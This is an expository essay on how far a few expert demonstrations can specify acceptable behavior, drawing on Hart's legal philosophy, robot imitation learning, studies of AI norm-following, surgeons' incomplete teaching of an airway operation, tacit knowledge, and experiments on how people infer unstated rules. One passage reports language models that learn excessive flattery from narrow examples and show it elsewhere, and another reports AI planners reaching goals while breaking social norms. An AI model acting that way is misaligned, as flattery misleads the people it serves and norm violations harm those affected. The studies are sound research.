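# How Far a Few Expert Examples Can Specify Acceptable Behavior

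## What an example shows and what it leaves open

Learning from demonstration means learning to do something by watching someone do it rather than following written instructions. Children and apprentices learn much of what they know this way, and engineers use recorded demonstrations to train robots and language models. A demonstration shows one way of doing the task that the teacher accepts, but it is a much poorer guide to which other ways the teacher would accept. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gives an example of this difficulty in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). A father takes off his hat as he enters a church and tells his son, "Look: this is the right way to behave on such occasions."

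The son has watched his father take off his hat in church, but he still can't tell how much of what he saw he has to copy. He doesn't know whether he may use the other hand, whether it matters how fast the hat came off or that it went under the seat, or whether he may put it back on while they are still inside. Hart thinks the boy will mostly manage by using common sense, some knowledge of what adults think important, and a feeling for what sort of occasion church is, none of which he got from watching his father.

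Another father tells his son that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering a church. This boy knows which features count, so he doesn't have to wonder whether he may use his left hand. Hart argues that this advantage is real but smaller than it looks. A rule that no vehicle may enter the park plainly covers cars and buses, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Further rules about how to interpret "vehicle" don't settle the question, since they too consist of general words. Somebody has to decide whether the toy car is enough like a car in the ways that matter, which is roughly how a boy who has only his father's example has to reason. Hart calls this remaining doubt open texture. He traces it to the rule-makers' ignorance of the future and to a resulting gap in their aims. They never thought of toy cars, so they never decided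 how much peace and quiet they would give up for the children's fun.

In *Show or tell?* (2023), Sumers, Ho and colleagues paired 416 people to play an online game with colored shapes, some worth a point and some worth minus one. Only the teacher could see the values. Some teachers typed messages, while others replayed the level as the learner watched. As the rule behind the values grew more complex, both methods got worse, and demonstration got worse faster. Learners who had only watched also tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one, though this effect was weak. In a second experiment, the researchers hid the colors and shapes from some teachers, who could then see only which objects were worth collecting. Typed teaching became much less effective, while demonstration hardly changed. So the advantage of words depends on the teacher being able to name what matters. With physical skills,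 teachers often can't. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

### Terms, and how examples reach a machine

A demonstration is one recorded performance of a task, used as an example of how to do it. The demonstrator is the person or system that performs the task, and the demonstration set is all the demonstrations a learner gets. In robotics, the record usually has a fixed form. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) defines a demonstration as a sequence of pairs, each containing a state and the action the demonstrator took in it. This format doesn't record which actions the demonstrator considered and rejected, or why.

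A norm is a standard for which ways of doing a task are acceptable, whether or not anyone has written it down. People can recite some norms, such as traffic laws. They follow and enforce others without being able to put them into words, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) call these implicit norms in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*. A prohibition is a norm that rules out an action even when it would get the task done. An exception is a situation in which the usual way of doing the task is wrong. For example, a firefighter who runs into a burning church should keep the helmet on, despite the custom of removing hats in church.

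AI systems often complete a task in an unacceptable way. *NormAct* (2026) reports tests of three AI planners on physical tasks where an unstated social norm applied. The planners reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. A hint naming only the norm's broad category raised compliance to 43.9%, so in at least some of the failures, the planners were able to follow the norm but had not recognized that it applied.

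One way for a robot to learn from examples is behavior cloning, in which it learns a mapping from situations to the demonstrator's actions. Another is inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation, under which no other behavior would score higher than the demonstrator's. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) compares the two on a drive across a city. A robot trained by behavior cloning learns to turn right at a particular intersection and may fail at one the expert never visited. A robot using inverse reinforcement learning may infer that the expert prefers fast roads with few stop signs, and can apply that anywhere. But many reward functions explain the same drive, including one that gives every action a zero.

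A user can put examples in a language model's prompt, where they guide its answer without changing the model itself. A developer can instead use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further to reproduce example responses. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave models the same information both ways and found that the models often generalized more flexibly when it was in the prompt, though not always.

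### Counting the rules that fit

A single example can fit many different rules. Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe everything that could matter when a man bares his head, such as whether the building is a church, whether a service is on, whether he uses his right hand, and whether he is quick about it. Suppose also that, for each feature, a rule either requires it to be as the father showed it or ignores it. Then 2^10, or 1,024, different rules fit the father's performance, ranging from one that requires an exact copy to one that accepts anything.

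Now an uncle does it differently in four respects, and his way is fine too. Every rule that required any of those four features is wrong. Six features remain in doubt, which leaves 2^6, or 64, rules. A third man who did exactly what the father did would remove none of them, because a feature that is the same in every example stays in doubt however many examples there are. This is a reason to care more about variety than quantity in a demonstration set. *Physical AI* cites work that distinguishes new environments and objects from repeats under the same conditions.

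This first count makes the learner's task look easier, because it allows only the exceptions that those simple rules can express. Ten features make 1,024 possible situations. If the norm can have any pattern of exceptions, the behavior can be right or wrong in each situation regardless of the others, which gives 2^1024 possible patterns. Each example settles one situation, so five examples of different situations leave 2^1019 patterns, a number with 307 digits.

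In any situation the learner hasn't seen, the behavior is acceptable under exactly half of the patterns that fit the five examples and wrong under the other half. So unless the learner already thinks some patterns are more likely than others, the examples give it no information about a sixth case. Hart wrote that rule-makers could provide for everything in advance only if the world had a finite number of features and they knew every combination. The ten-feature world meets that condition, so someone could write down all 1,024 verdicts, but a learner with five examples would still be missing 1,019 of them.

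So every learner that goes beyond its examples adds assumptions. *Limitations*, a section of an artificial intelligence textbook, explains that learning in general requires more than data. The learner also needs a bias, most commonly a preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits. What counts as simple depends on the learner's vocabulary. A boy who has the idea of a place of worship can cover chapels and cathedrals with one short rule, while a boy without it needs a list. The 64 in the first count also rested on the assumption that the norm has a very simple form, and neither performance gave any evidence for that.

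*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) measured such assumptions from outside, using GPT-3 models that are now several generations old. Its prompts contained examples that fit two features equally well, such as the sentiment of a text and its punctuation. The models relied on sentiment, which is usually what a person would want. When the researchers wanted the other feature, a plain instruction or more informative labels did not always overcome a strong bias.

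### Four gaps

The learner's own assumptions matter most in four places: situations never met, actions never tempting, reasons never stated, and habits that look like rules.

Any set of demonstrations leaves out most situations, and a robot that copies the expert tends to end up in the ones left out. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes how small errors take the robot into states the expert rarely or never visited, where it makes larger errors. If the expert never drifts off course, the demonstrations don't show how to recover. One remedy is to let the robot act, then ask the expert what the right action would have been in the states it reached. This adds examples where the robot needs them but takes more of the expert's time.

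The problem is different for language models, because training on one topic can change what they do on others. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) examines models that learn a behavior, such as excessive flattery, from examples in a narrow domain and then show it elsewhere. When training updated the whole model, the spread increased with how well the model had learned the behavior, and adjusting the training settings generally could not reduce one without reducing the other. Training has therefore already affected what these models will do in situations the examples don't cover, before anyone specifies what they should do there.

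Examples may not show whether the things an expert never does are forbidden. The father doesn't set fire to the hymn books, but his son can't learn from this whether there is a rule against it, because his father had no wish to. Hart remarks in *Sovereign and Subject*, an earlier chapter of the same book, that some laws prohibit things many people would never think of doing, so a learner can't discover those laws by watching those people. Avoiding an action is evidence of a rule against it when the action would have helped the expert. Otherwise, the learner has to assume either that actions missing from the examples are allowed or that they are forbidden.

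In *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model controls a newcomer in a simulated café or shop whose community has a hidden, arbitrary norm. During a learning period, the newcomer can watch the others, and anyone who breaks the norm gets a red X that everybody can see. In every test episode that follows, the shortest way to the newcomer's goal breaks the norm. The best model, Claude Opus 5, finished its task without a violation in 55.3% of test episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0%, and in 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its difficulty was in discovering the norm.

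The models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other people's, and hardly at all from watching others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, believed that it had to keep its distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 unpunished moves that contradicted this belief, but revised it only when one of its own moves was penalized. This is a problem for teaching by demonstration, since most demonstration sets contain only compliance. Part of the effect may come from the setup, because the models kept a permanent record of violations but could look back over only the last ten steps of ordinary behavior. That would not explain why they learned more from their own violations than from others'.

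The reason behind an example determines how it applies to new cases. A custom of taking off hats at the door also requires a boy to switch off his loud radio if the custom is meant to show respect for the place, but not if it is only about hats. Asking the demonstrator for the reason works less well than one would hope. Experts leave out steps they no longer notice themselves taking. Leibo and colleagues argue that with implicit norms, people often act first and find a justification afterwards, so the reason a demonstrator gives may not be the one that guided the performance.

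Habits are hard to tell from rules for someone who records only what people do, because both produce regular behavior. *Sovereign and Subject* compares a group that goes to the cinema on Saturday nights with a group whose men bare their heads in church. Hart says the difference is in how people treat a deviation. They criticize someone who breaks a rule, whereas no one is criticized for missing the cinema. The group generally regards the criticism as justified, and the person criticized usually agrees.

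Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested whether language models can make this distinction. A small model, with a second model editing its messages to fit in, joined a debate as a newcomer. The other agents shared their reasoning only with those who followed a hidden norm, such as putting a certain symbol in every message. Individual agents also had quirks that nobody enforced. The newcomer copied the quirks along with the norm, and the setups that followed the norm best copied the most quirks. The researchers then limited replies to 200 words and chose quirks that took many words, such as writing a sonnet before the answer. Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply in nearly every setup. A selective learner would have dropped the sonnet, just as preschool children drop a pointless action when it has a downside for them.

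Li and colleagues got a better result from a stronger model. They gave all the other agents in the community a meaningless habit, and GPT-5.6 Sol never treated it as the norm. The model also kept its perfect score on six of the eight norms they tested. But they had picked those eight because the model already solved them perfectly. Their world also marks each violation with a red X. Good performances contain no violations to mark, so a learner that sees only good performances must separate the expert's rules from the expert's habits in some other way.

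## Surgeons teaching an emergency airway operation

One way to learn which parts of a performance matter is to ask the expert. Surgeons usually explain an operation to trainees while demonstrating it. How much this helps depends on how much of their method they can put into words. A group at the University of Southern California measured this for open cricothyrotomy, an emergency airway operation.

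Doctors use the operation when a patient can't breathe and they can't get a tube into the windpipe through the mouth or nose. The surgeon makes a short vertical cut in the front of the neck, feels for the membrane just below the Adam's apple, cuts across it, widens the opening and slides in a tube. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, describe the operation as relatively straightforward, and their checklist for it has only 17 steps.

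### What the surgeons left out

In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), Sullivan and colleagues filmed three experts teaching the operation and transcribed what they said. The researchers then interviewed the three using cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for drawing out the knowledge and decisions behind skilled work. They interviewed three more surgeons the same way and drew up a "gold standard" list of 46 steps. The filmed lessons left out many of these steps.

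| Kind of step | Number on the list | Average number left out | Share left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 14 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 | 73% |

The surgeons named about half of the 27 actions but said how to do only three or four of them (13%). Across all three kinds of step, an average lesson covered about 18 of the 46, or 40%.

Each interview began with the surgeon describing the operation without help. These descriptions covered 44% of the list on average and were almost as incomplete as the lessons, so the surgeons probably hadn't been simplifying things for their students. The interviewer's prompts raised the average to 66%, which still left out about 15 steps.

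These averages cover very few people. The 73% for decisions represents eleven omissions in fifteen chances, so one surgeon who mentioned more could have changed it considerably. The list also can't include a step that every surgeon forgot to mention, so the true gaps may be larger. But if it includes steps that some good surgeons do differently or skip, some of what the researchers counted as omissions were disagreements.

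Other medical educators give similar figures for experts in general. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, a review of training for the care of newborns, reports that experts fail to describe about 70% of critical decisions. *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education* adds that teachers may fill the gaps in their memory with faulty assumptions. In that case, a student would miss some steps and learn others incorrectly, with no easy way to tell which.

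### Why experts leave things out

The usual explanation is that practice makes a skill automatic. A beginner has to concentrate on each movement and can therefore describe it. After years of repetition, the movements run together and no longer need attention, so the expert has little to describe. Campbell and colleagues put this strongly, writing that people can no longer consciously access automated knowledge.

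The airway study fits this explanation only in part. The surgeons recalled about eleven omitted steps when prompted, so they could still reach that knowledge. Practice is also a slightly awkward explanation, because even expert surgeons don't perform this operation very often. Demirel, Butler and colleagues, in *A hierarchical task analysis of cricothyroidotomy procedure*, also note how rarely clinicians get experience of it. If its steps have become automatic, this must be largely because surgeons make the same movements in other operations. Sullivan and colleagues recorded what the surgeons left out but did not test why, and some of it may have seemed too obvious to say.

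The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that we can know more than we can tell, and he called this kind of knowledge tacit. The sociologist Harry Collins, who has spent much of his career studying what stops people from telling it, divides it into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies but can't explain, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge, such as the rules of a language, belongs to a society, and people draw on it by living in that society. Henry, in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, points out that Polanyi was more interested in the process of knowing than in sorting knowledge by whether anyone could put it into words.

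This sorting is useful for teaching. The steps that surgeons recalled when prompted were relational, and a better interview might find more of them. Knowing how the membrane feels under a fingertip is probably somatic, so a student would have to learn it by touching necks. A surgeon's sense of when colleagues would think the operation justified may be partly collective.

Collins's best example of such knowledge passing from one person to another comes from *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000), for which he followed a group of physicists in Glasgow who were trying to learn a measurement from a team in Moscow. The experimenter hangs a small cylinder of sapphire from a loop of thread, sets it vibrating in a vacuum and times how slowly the vibration dies away. The slower the decay, the higher the crystal's quality factor, or Q. Friction in the thread or its clamp drains energy,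 which makes the measured Q lower than the crystal's true Q. For about 20 years the Moscow team had reported values of up to 4 × 10^8, while nobody elsewhere had got much above 5 × 10^7.

The Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Chekhov then spent a week in Glasgow. They did not measure a high Q on either visit. Chekhov came back for another week in June 1999, and they measured a Q of over 10^8.

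The group learned several things from watching Chekhov that they hadn't picked up from the published work. He hung the crystal from a very short thread, while they had been using long ones. A published diagram showed a short thread, but a reader could easily take the drawing as schematic. He also did his trial runs in a poorer vacuum, which halved the pumping time. Above all, they learned to keep trying for longer. They would have accepted a reading after a morning of consistent runs, whereas Chekhov would make tiny adjustments for days before he believed it.

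Some of what Chekhov knew could not be put into words. The Moscow team had written that a fatty film on the thread, such as pork fat, was important, but nobody could say how much to use. Chekhov sometimes greased a thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group copied the ear method and found by trial and error that only some people had suitable skin.

The Glasgow group did more than watch Chekhov. They worked beside him for some 90 hours in one week, and he would predict that a certain change would make the reading worse, which it then did. They learned from this which variations he would reject, which they could not have learned from a film of his successful runs. Personal contact was not strictly necessary, however, since an Australian group briefly reported repeating the Moscow result independently in July 1999. One of Glasgow's earlier failures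 also had a more mundane cause: the piece of sapphire Chekhov had left them was not as good as he had said.

Collins calls one of the obstacles in this story mismatched salience. The expert and the learner pay attention to different things, so the expert doesn't realize what needs saying and the learner doesn't know what to ask. This may also explain some of the surgeons' omissions, whether or not the missing steps were automatic.

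An expert's account can include unnecessary requirements as well as leave out necessary ones. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied British laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser. Nobody he spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone. One laboratory that had succeeded passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to meet this standard found it impossible. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked.

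### How an interviewer draws the knowledge out

*Cognitive Task Analysis* (Brown, Power and Gore, 2024) describes three phases of the method. The researcher draws out the expert's knowledge, analyzes it, and then records it in a form other people can use.

Campbell and colleagues interviewed six trauma surgeons one at a time about the airway operation. They asked each surgeon about the goal, the equipment, the main steps, the reasons for and against operating, when to choose each alternative at a decision, and the standard for a successful result. They turned each interview into a written procedure and sent it back to that surgeon for correction. Then they merged the six procedures into one document, which all six surgeons reviewed. They based the checklist, the lecture and a guide for students to use while practicing on this document.

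An expert can answer such broad questions and still leave out whatever has become automatic. *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026) describes three interviews with more specific questions, which Militello's team designed so that US Navy instructors could use them without long training. In the shortest, the expert breaks the task into three to six steps and says which ones take difficult thinking. The interviewer draws the steps on a whiteboard and circles the hard ones, usually in under 20 minutes.

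A longer interview, the knowledge audit, covers aspects of expertise such as spotting anomalies, improvising, and working around equipment limits. The expert gives a real example of each. The interviewer then asks what the expert noticed, what strategy they used, and what makes that part of the job hard.

In the simulation interview, the expert works through a made-up case and then reviews its main events. For each event, the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, how they interpreted the situation, what they did, which actions they considered and rejected, and where a less experienced person would struggle. The answers about rejected actions provide information that a recorded demonstration leaves out.

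Questions about novices can also help experts recall steps they no longer think about. A surgeon who steadies the windpipe without noticing may still remember a student who let it slip. In *Understanding the Cognitive Demands, Skills, and Assessment Approaches for Endotracheal Intubation*, a study of putting a breathing tube in through the mouth, interviewers asked about novices' main difficulties and about what a doctor sees or feels when the blade that holds the airway open is in the right place. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, a guide for building tests of surgical skill, has interviewers ask surgeons for examples of ineffective performance and for errors they have made or seen.

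None of these questions is directly about what an expert would never do. The closest ones, about reasons against operating and about rejected actions, mostly elicit prohibitions that some case has brought to mind. If an action is so plainly wrong that no surgeon would consider it, no surgeon will report having rejected it. Most human students don't need to hear about such actions, but a learner without their common sense might.

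Campbell and colleagues tested whether the interviews improved teaching. They randomly assigned 26 medical students and surgical residents to two groups. Both groups had a lecture, a demonstration on a model and guided practice, but one group's materials came from the interviews. That group scored 17.75 out of 19 on the checklist, against 15.14 for the other. Participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 10 on 14 points. The gap was widest by far for recognizing when not to operate, with averages of 9.00 and 5.14. The groups were almost equally confident about finding the place to cut, which a demonstration shows plainly.

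The ordinary lecture also covered reasons not to operate, so including them was not enough to make students confident about them. But confidence is a weak measure, and the scored exercise did not test whether students would correctly decide not to operate, because all of them had to perform the operation on a model. The groups also had different instructors, and the one who taught from the new materials was one of the surgeons interviewed for them. The table of confidence ratings lists 10 and 21 people, but the groups in the trial had 12 and 14.

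### How many experts to ask

Researchers have not settled on how many experts to interview. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, a meta-analysis, found seven articles that described their interviews, and all seven had used more than one expert. The joint EAES-SAGES framework suggests interviewing typically more than 15 experts, depending on how new and complex the procedure is, or stopping when further interviews add nothing. For *Stepwise development of a simulation environment for operating room teams*, researchers interviewed five surgeons, four nurses and four anesthetists about a spinal procedure, watched ten operations, and had a panel of experts agree on the result.

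In the airway study, each surgeon still missed about a third of the 46 listed steps after prompting. If different surgeons' omissions were unrelated, two interviews would leave about five steps unmentioned, three would leave one or two, and four would probably leave none, so three or four surgeons would be enough. But their omissions are probably related, since surgeons with similar training are likely to have stopped noticing the same things. A step that they all perform without thinking could go unmentioned in 15 interviews. The rough estimate also assumes that the 46-step list, which itself came from interviews, is complete.

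Asking experts better questions may improve a description more than adding experts does. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, ten trauma surgeons described an emergency shunt procedure. Nine described it on their own, five of them with instruments and visual aids. The tenth, chosen at random, was interviewed using cognitive task analysis and gave a description about 70% more complete and accurate than the others. Because only one surgeon was interviewed, and that surgeon may have been unusually articulate, the size of the advantage is uncertain.

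Stopping when interviews add nothing new works better for finding the ordinary steps than for finding exceptions. Every surgeon who has done the operation has been through them, but a patient for whom the usual cut would have been a mistake may have turned up only once, in one surgeon's career. A researcher could hear ten matching accounts and stop before interviewing that surgeon.

Experts can also agree because they share local habits. *Human reliability analysis of bronchoscope-assisted percutaneous dilatational tracheostomy* used a few experts from one hospital to analyze another airway operation. Its researchers advise readers to treat the result as a first draft and to be cautious about accepting it as "a correct way" to operate.

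### What a student could learn by watching

Sullivan and colleagues compared transcripts with their list, so they measured only what the surgeons said. A student who could also see the operation might pick up many of the 14 actions that the average lesson left out. Campbell's checklist has the surgeon steady the windpipe with the non-dominant hand, make a vertical cut in the neck and then cut crosswise through the membrane. A student can see all of these steps without being told about them. Watching helps less when the surgeon confirms the position of the membrane by touch, because the student can't feel what the surgeon feels.

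Unspoken decisions are much harder to pick up. A decision step sets out what to do under each of several conditions, and a single operation shows what the surgeon did under one of them. If each of the five decisions had just two outcomes, the operation could go 32 different ways, and a demonstration would show one. Brown and colleagues similarly say that an observer can see when a manager makes a decision and what steps follow, but has more trouble seeing how and why the manager made it.

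The decision not to operate is the extreme case, because when a surgeon rightly decides against a cricothyrotomy, there is nothing to film. A thousand excellent recordings of the operation would therefore leave out every patient who should not have it, and a learner could not tell from the recordings that such patients exist.

So the 51% probably overstates how many of the actions a watching student would miss, while the 73% is likely to be closer for decisions. These are guesses about students, because the researchers did not test what students learned from the filmed lessons. The surgeons also knew they were teaching, which can change how an expert performs. A language model trained on the transcripts would miss the movements that a student in the room could see, and a robot trained on silent film would miss the surgeons' explanations. Neither would get the decisions that the surgeons left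 unspoken.

Some researchers want AI systems to model the thinking behind expert behavior. In *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour*, Yuan (2026) argues that demonstrations and preferences show what experts choose but not how they interpret the constraints they work under. In Yuan's model, constraints (C), such as a shortage of time, bring an expert's professional commitments (I), such as efficiency and craftsmanship, into conflict. Over many such conflicts, the expert settles on stable priorities, which guide action (A). Yuan writes this as A = h(g(f(C, I))), where f gives the conflict, g turns it into priorities, and h turns the priorities into action.

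Different commitments can lead to the same action, so an observer can't infer I from A alone. Reward functions raise the same problem, so it isn't specific to professional identity. The model is also purely conceptual, and its three functions have no definite form, so nobody could yet fit it to a real surgeon. To learn a particular surgeon's priorities, a researcher would still need to ask, or to present a case in which different priorities call for different actions.

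## What people infer about actions no rule mentions

A student who has watched a surgeon operate ten times has seen only a few of the things a surgeon could do. If the student thinks of a new way to handle an unexpected problem, those ten operations don't show whether it would be acceptable, so the student has to fall back on a default. Philosophers call such a default a closure principle, because it closes the gaps a set of rules leaves. The principle of natural liberty permits whatever is not forbidden, while the principle of residual prohibition forbids whatever is not permitted. Adults use both, depending largely on the kind of rule they have learned.

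### Two rules for four barns

In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) told adults about a farm where the mice have to follow the Rules of Mice. The farm has a red, a blue, a yellow and a green barn, and the rule book has only two rules. One group of 40 people read that mice are allowed to visit the red barn and the yellow barn, a second group of 40 read that mice must not visit them, and a third group of 40 read that mice must visit them. Everyone then rated a mouse's visit to the green barn on scales from 1 to 6.

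| Rules the adults read | How permissible | How forbidden | How obligatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two permissions | 1.93 | 5.02 | 1.34 |
| Two prohibitions | 5.74 | 1.52 | 2.36 |
| Two obligations | 4.02 | 2.68 | 1.32 |

People who read permissions thought the green barn was off limits, and people who read prohibitions thought Marky could go in. This replicates a result Nichols and Gaus published in 2018. Obligations had a weaker effect. Adults who read them mostly denied that the green barn was forbidden, but their permissibility ratings were not reliably above the middle of the scale.

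The participants knew that the book had only two rules, and therefore that no third rule dealt with the green barn. That alone doesn't settle whether Marky may go in, and the groups drew opposite conclusions from it. But knowing that the list was complete made the absence of a rule much more informative than it usually is. An apprentice surgeon, for example, isn't told that the operations they have watched include everything a surgeon may do.

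Nichols and Gaus also taught some people a prohibition and a permission together. These people still tended to assume that other actions were allowed. The assumption was weaker when an action could do harm.

Stegall and colleagues told a simpler version of the story to 103 children aged four to six. Of the children who heard that two barns were okay, 23 of 34 said the green barn was not okay, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Of those who heard that two barns were not okay, 25 of 35 said the green one was okay, and older children were more likely to say so. The children differed most from adults after hearing that mice have to go into two barns. In that group, 23 of 33 said it was not okay to go into the green one.

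*Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026) reports results from 115 adults and 120 children in the same age range. Stegall and colleagues were still recruiting toward a planned 120 children, so this is probably the finished version of their project and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Adults and children again drew on closure principles, but children who had learned only prohibitions remained restrictive about new actions until the age of five.

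One possible reason is that a four-year-old takes the two forbidden barns as examples of a broader rule, perhaps against going into barns, while an adult takes them as a complete list. Both readings are reasonable, but they give opposite answers about the green barn. Stegall and colleagues offer other explanations. Young children tend to enforce norms strictly and often confuse what someone shouldn't do with what someone can't do. The adults' answers may also be partly cultural, because people in societies with tighter norms might be less ready to assume that they are free once they have done their duty.

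### Why the teacher chose these rules

*Closure*, a chapter of Nichols's book *Rational Rules* (2021), argues that people could acquire the assumption of liberty through pedagogical sampling. The learner assumes that the teacher knows the rules and is trying to be informative, then asks which set of rules would have led such a teacher to choose these examples.

Suppose a teacher is going to name two forbidden barns out of four, and names red and yellow. Blue and green could each be allowed or forbidden, which leaves four possibilities, and the learner starts out thinking they are equally likely. If only red and yellow are forbidden, the teacher had no other pair to name. If just one of the other two is also forbidden, the teacher could have named any of three pairs, so the chance of hearing this one was 1 in 3. If all four are forbidden, there were six pairs, and the chance was 1 in 6.

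Green is allowed in two of these cases, the one where only red and yellow are forbidden and the one where blue is the third forbidden barn. The probability that Marky may go into the green barn is therefore (1 + 1/3) ÷ (1 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/6), which is 8/11, or about 73%. If the teacher names two allowed barns instead, the same calculation gives a 73% probability that green is forbidden. The same reasoning can therefore lead a learner to infer that an unmentioned action is probably allowed or probably forbidden, depending on what the teacher chose to list.

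This teacher picked at random from the true rules. A more helpful teacher would leave less doubt about actions no rule mentions. If the green barn were forbidden, a teacher who wanted to keep Marky out of trouble would have mentioned it. A helpful teacher would also list either what is allowed or what is forbidden, whichever is shorter. In a house where two of twenty rooms are off limits, it is quicker to name those two, so a visitor who hears a couple of prohibitions can guess that there aren't many more.

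The effect of harm fits this explanation as well. Someone told only that the red and yellow barns are off limits should not conclude that they may burn down the green one. A teacher doesn't state a rule against something the learner already knows is wrong. The lack of a rule against an action is therefore good evidence of permission only if the teacher would have thought a prohibition worth stating.

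It is less clear why people lean toward liberty when they have learned one rule of each kind, since the calculation gives no reason to lean either way. They may be relying on experience. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites research on family conversations showing that young children rarely receive explicit instruction about moral rules, and that what they do receive is mostly "no!" and "don't!" Someone who has learned most rules as prohibitions has some reason to expect that unmentioned actions are fine.

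Even "don't" can be ambiguous, because it can introduce either advice or a rule. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* gives "Don't approach rattlesnakes" as an example of advice and "Don't hit your brother" as an example of a rule. A learner who hears "Don't dax!", with a made-up verb, can't tell which it is. Learners who are inclined to hear a rule may decide that daxing is forbidden and pass this on to others, until what began as advice has become a norm.

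### The narrowest rule that fits

Closure principles apply to actions that no rule in a set covers. A learner who has only examples must also work out how broadly each rule applies.

Suppose a child sees adults object to three acts. The rule behind their objections might cover 4 acts, or it might cover 16, including those 4. All three acts are among those 4, so both rules fit. If each example is a random draw from the acts the rule covers, its probability is 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/16 under the wide one. For three examples, the probabilities are (1/4)^3 = 1/64 and (1/16)^3 = 1/4,096. The examples therefore favor the narrow rule by 64 to 1.

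This is the size principle. When several rules fit, each example has a likelihood of 1 divided by the size of the rule, so the smallest rule becomes more likely relative to the others with every example. The result also depends on the learner's earlier beliefs. If the child had started out thinking the wide rule ten times as likely, three examples would make the narrow rule only 6.4 times as likely as the wide one.

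Children seem to reason like this when they learn words. *Learning Moral Rules* (Lopez, 2018) describes an experiment with three- and four-year-olds. They applied a new word to dogs in general after hearing it used for one Dalmatian, but only to Dalmatians after hearing it used for three. If the word meant any dog, it would be a suspicious coincidence for all three to have spots.

Partington and colleagues tested whether people use the size principle to decide whom a rule applies to. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants. In most versions, the inhabitants belonged to two groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, and about a third of each group wore ribbons. A video showed four ribbon wearers, all from one group, and described each as breaking a rule. Participants then judged whether a ribbon wearer from the other group was breaking it too.

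The researchers varied the size of the group that the four rule-breakers came from. If that group makes up 20% of the islanders, a rule for everyone covers five times as many ribbon wearers as a rule for that group alone. Four examples then favor the narrow rule by 625 to 1 (5^4). If the group makes up half the islanders, the odds are 16 to 1, and if it makes up 80%, they are about 2.4 to 1.

People's answers moved in this direction. They applied the rule to the other group 28% of the time when the rule-breakers came from the 20% group, 39% when from half the island, and 48% when from the 80% group. But the change was much smaller than expected from the odds. At 625 to 1, a learner with no initial preference would almost never extend the rule to the other group.

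Partington and colleagues suggest that people may be biased toward rules that include everyone, but a fixed bias would not fully explain the results. If the percentages reflect how strongly people believed in the wider rule, people would have had to start out favoring it by about 240 to 1 in the 20% version but by only about 2 to 1 in the 80% version. They probably also gave each example less weight than the size principle prescribes, perhaps because they doubted that the four offenders in the video were chosen at random.

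In a second study, with 120 children, seven- and eight-year-olds also considered the size of the group. Five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everyone, whichever group the offenders came from. The younger children again read the rule broadly, this time in who they thought had to obey it.

### Doing something and allowing it

Many everyday moral rules forbid an action without forbidding people to let it happen. The rule against stealing, for example, forbids a person to steal but usually does not require them to stop others from stealing. Researchers call such rules act-based, while consequence-based rules also forbid allowing the outcome. Children grow up making this distinction even though parents seldom explain it.

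*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) argues that the size principle, which favors the smallest rule that fits the examples, can explain how children learn rules against causing an outcome but not against allowing it. The ways of causing an outcome are a subset of the ways of causing or allowing it, so if all the violations a child hears about are things people did, the rule against causing it is the smaller one that fits. Lopez, one of the researchers, gives the example of a child whom adults scold more for taking another child's cookie than for refusing to share his own. A few such occasions in different settings might be enough for the child to form a general distinction between causing and allowing.

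*Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the research, describes experiments in which people saw examples of someone breaking a rule by causing a certain outcome. They extended the rule to other ways of causing the outcome, but not to failing to prevent it. They counted failures to act as violations only when the examples had included some. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, add that a single violation was enough for people to infer an act-based rule.

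Under the size principle, one violation favors the act-based rule by only 2 to 1 if there are as many ways to allow an outcome as to cause it. The odds would be higher if every bystander who could have stepped in counted as allowing the outcome, but the principle doesn't specify how to count them. It seems more likely that people already expected the rule to be act-based.

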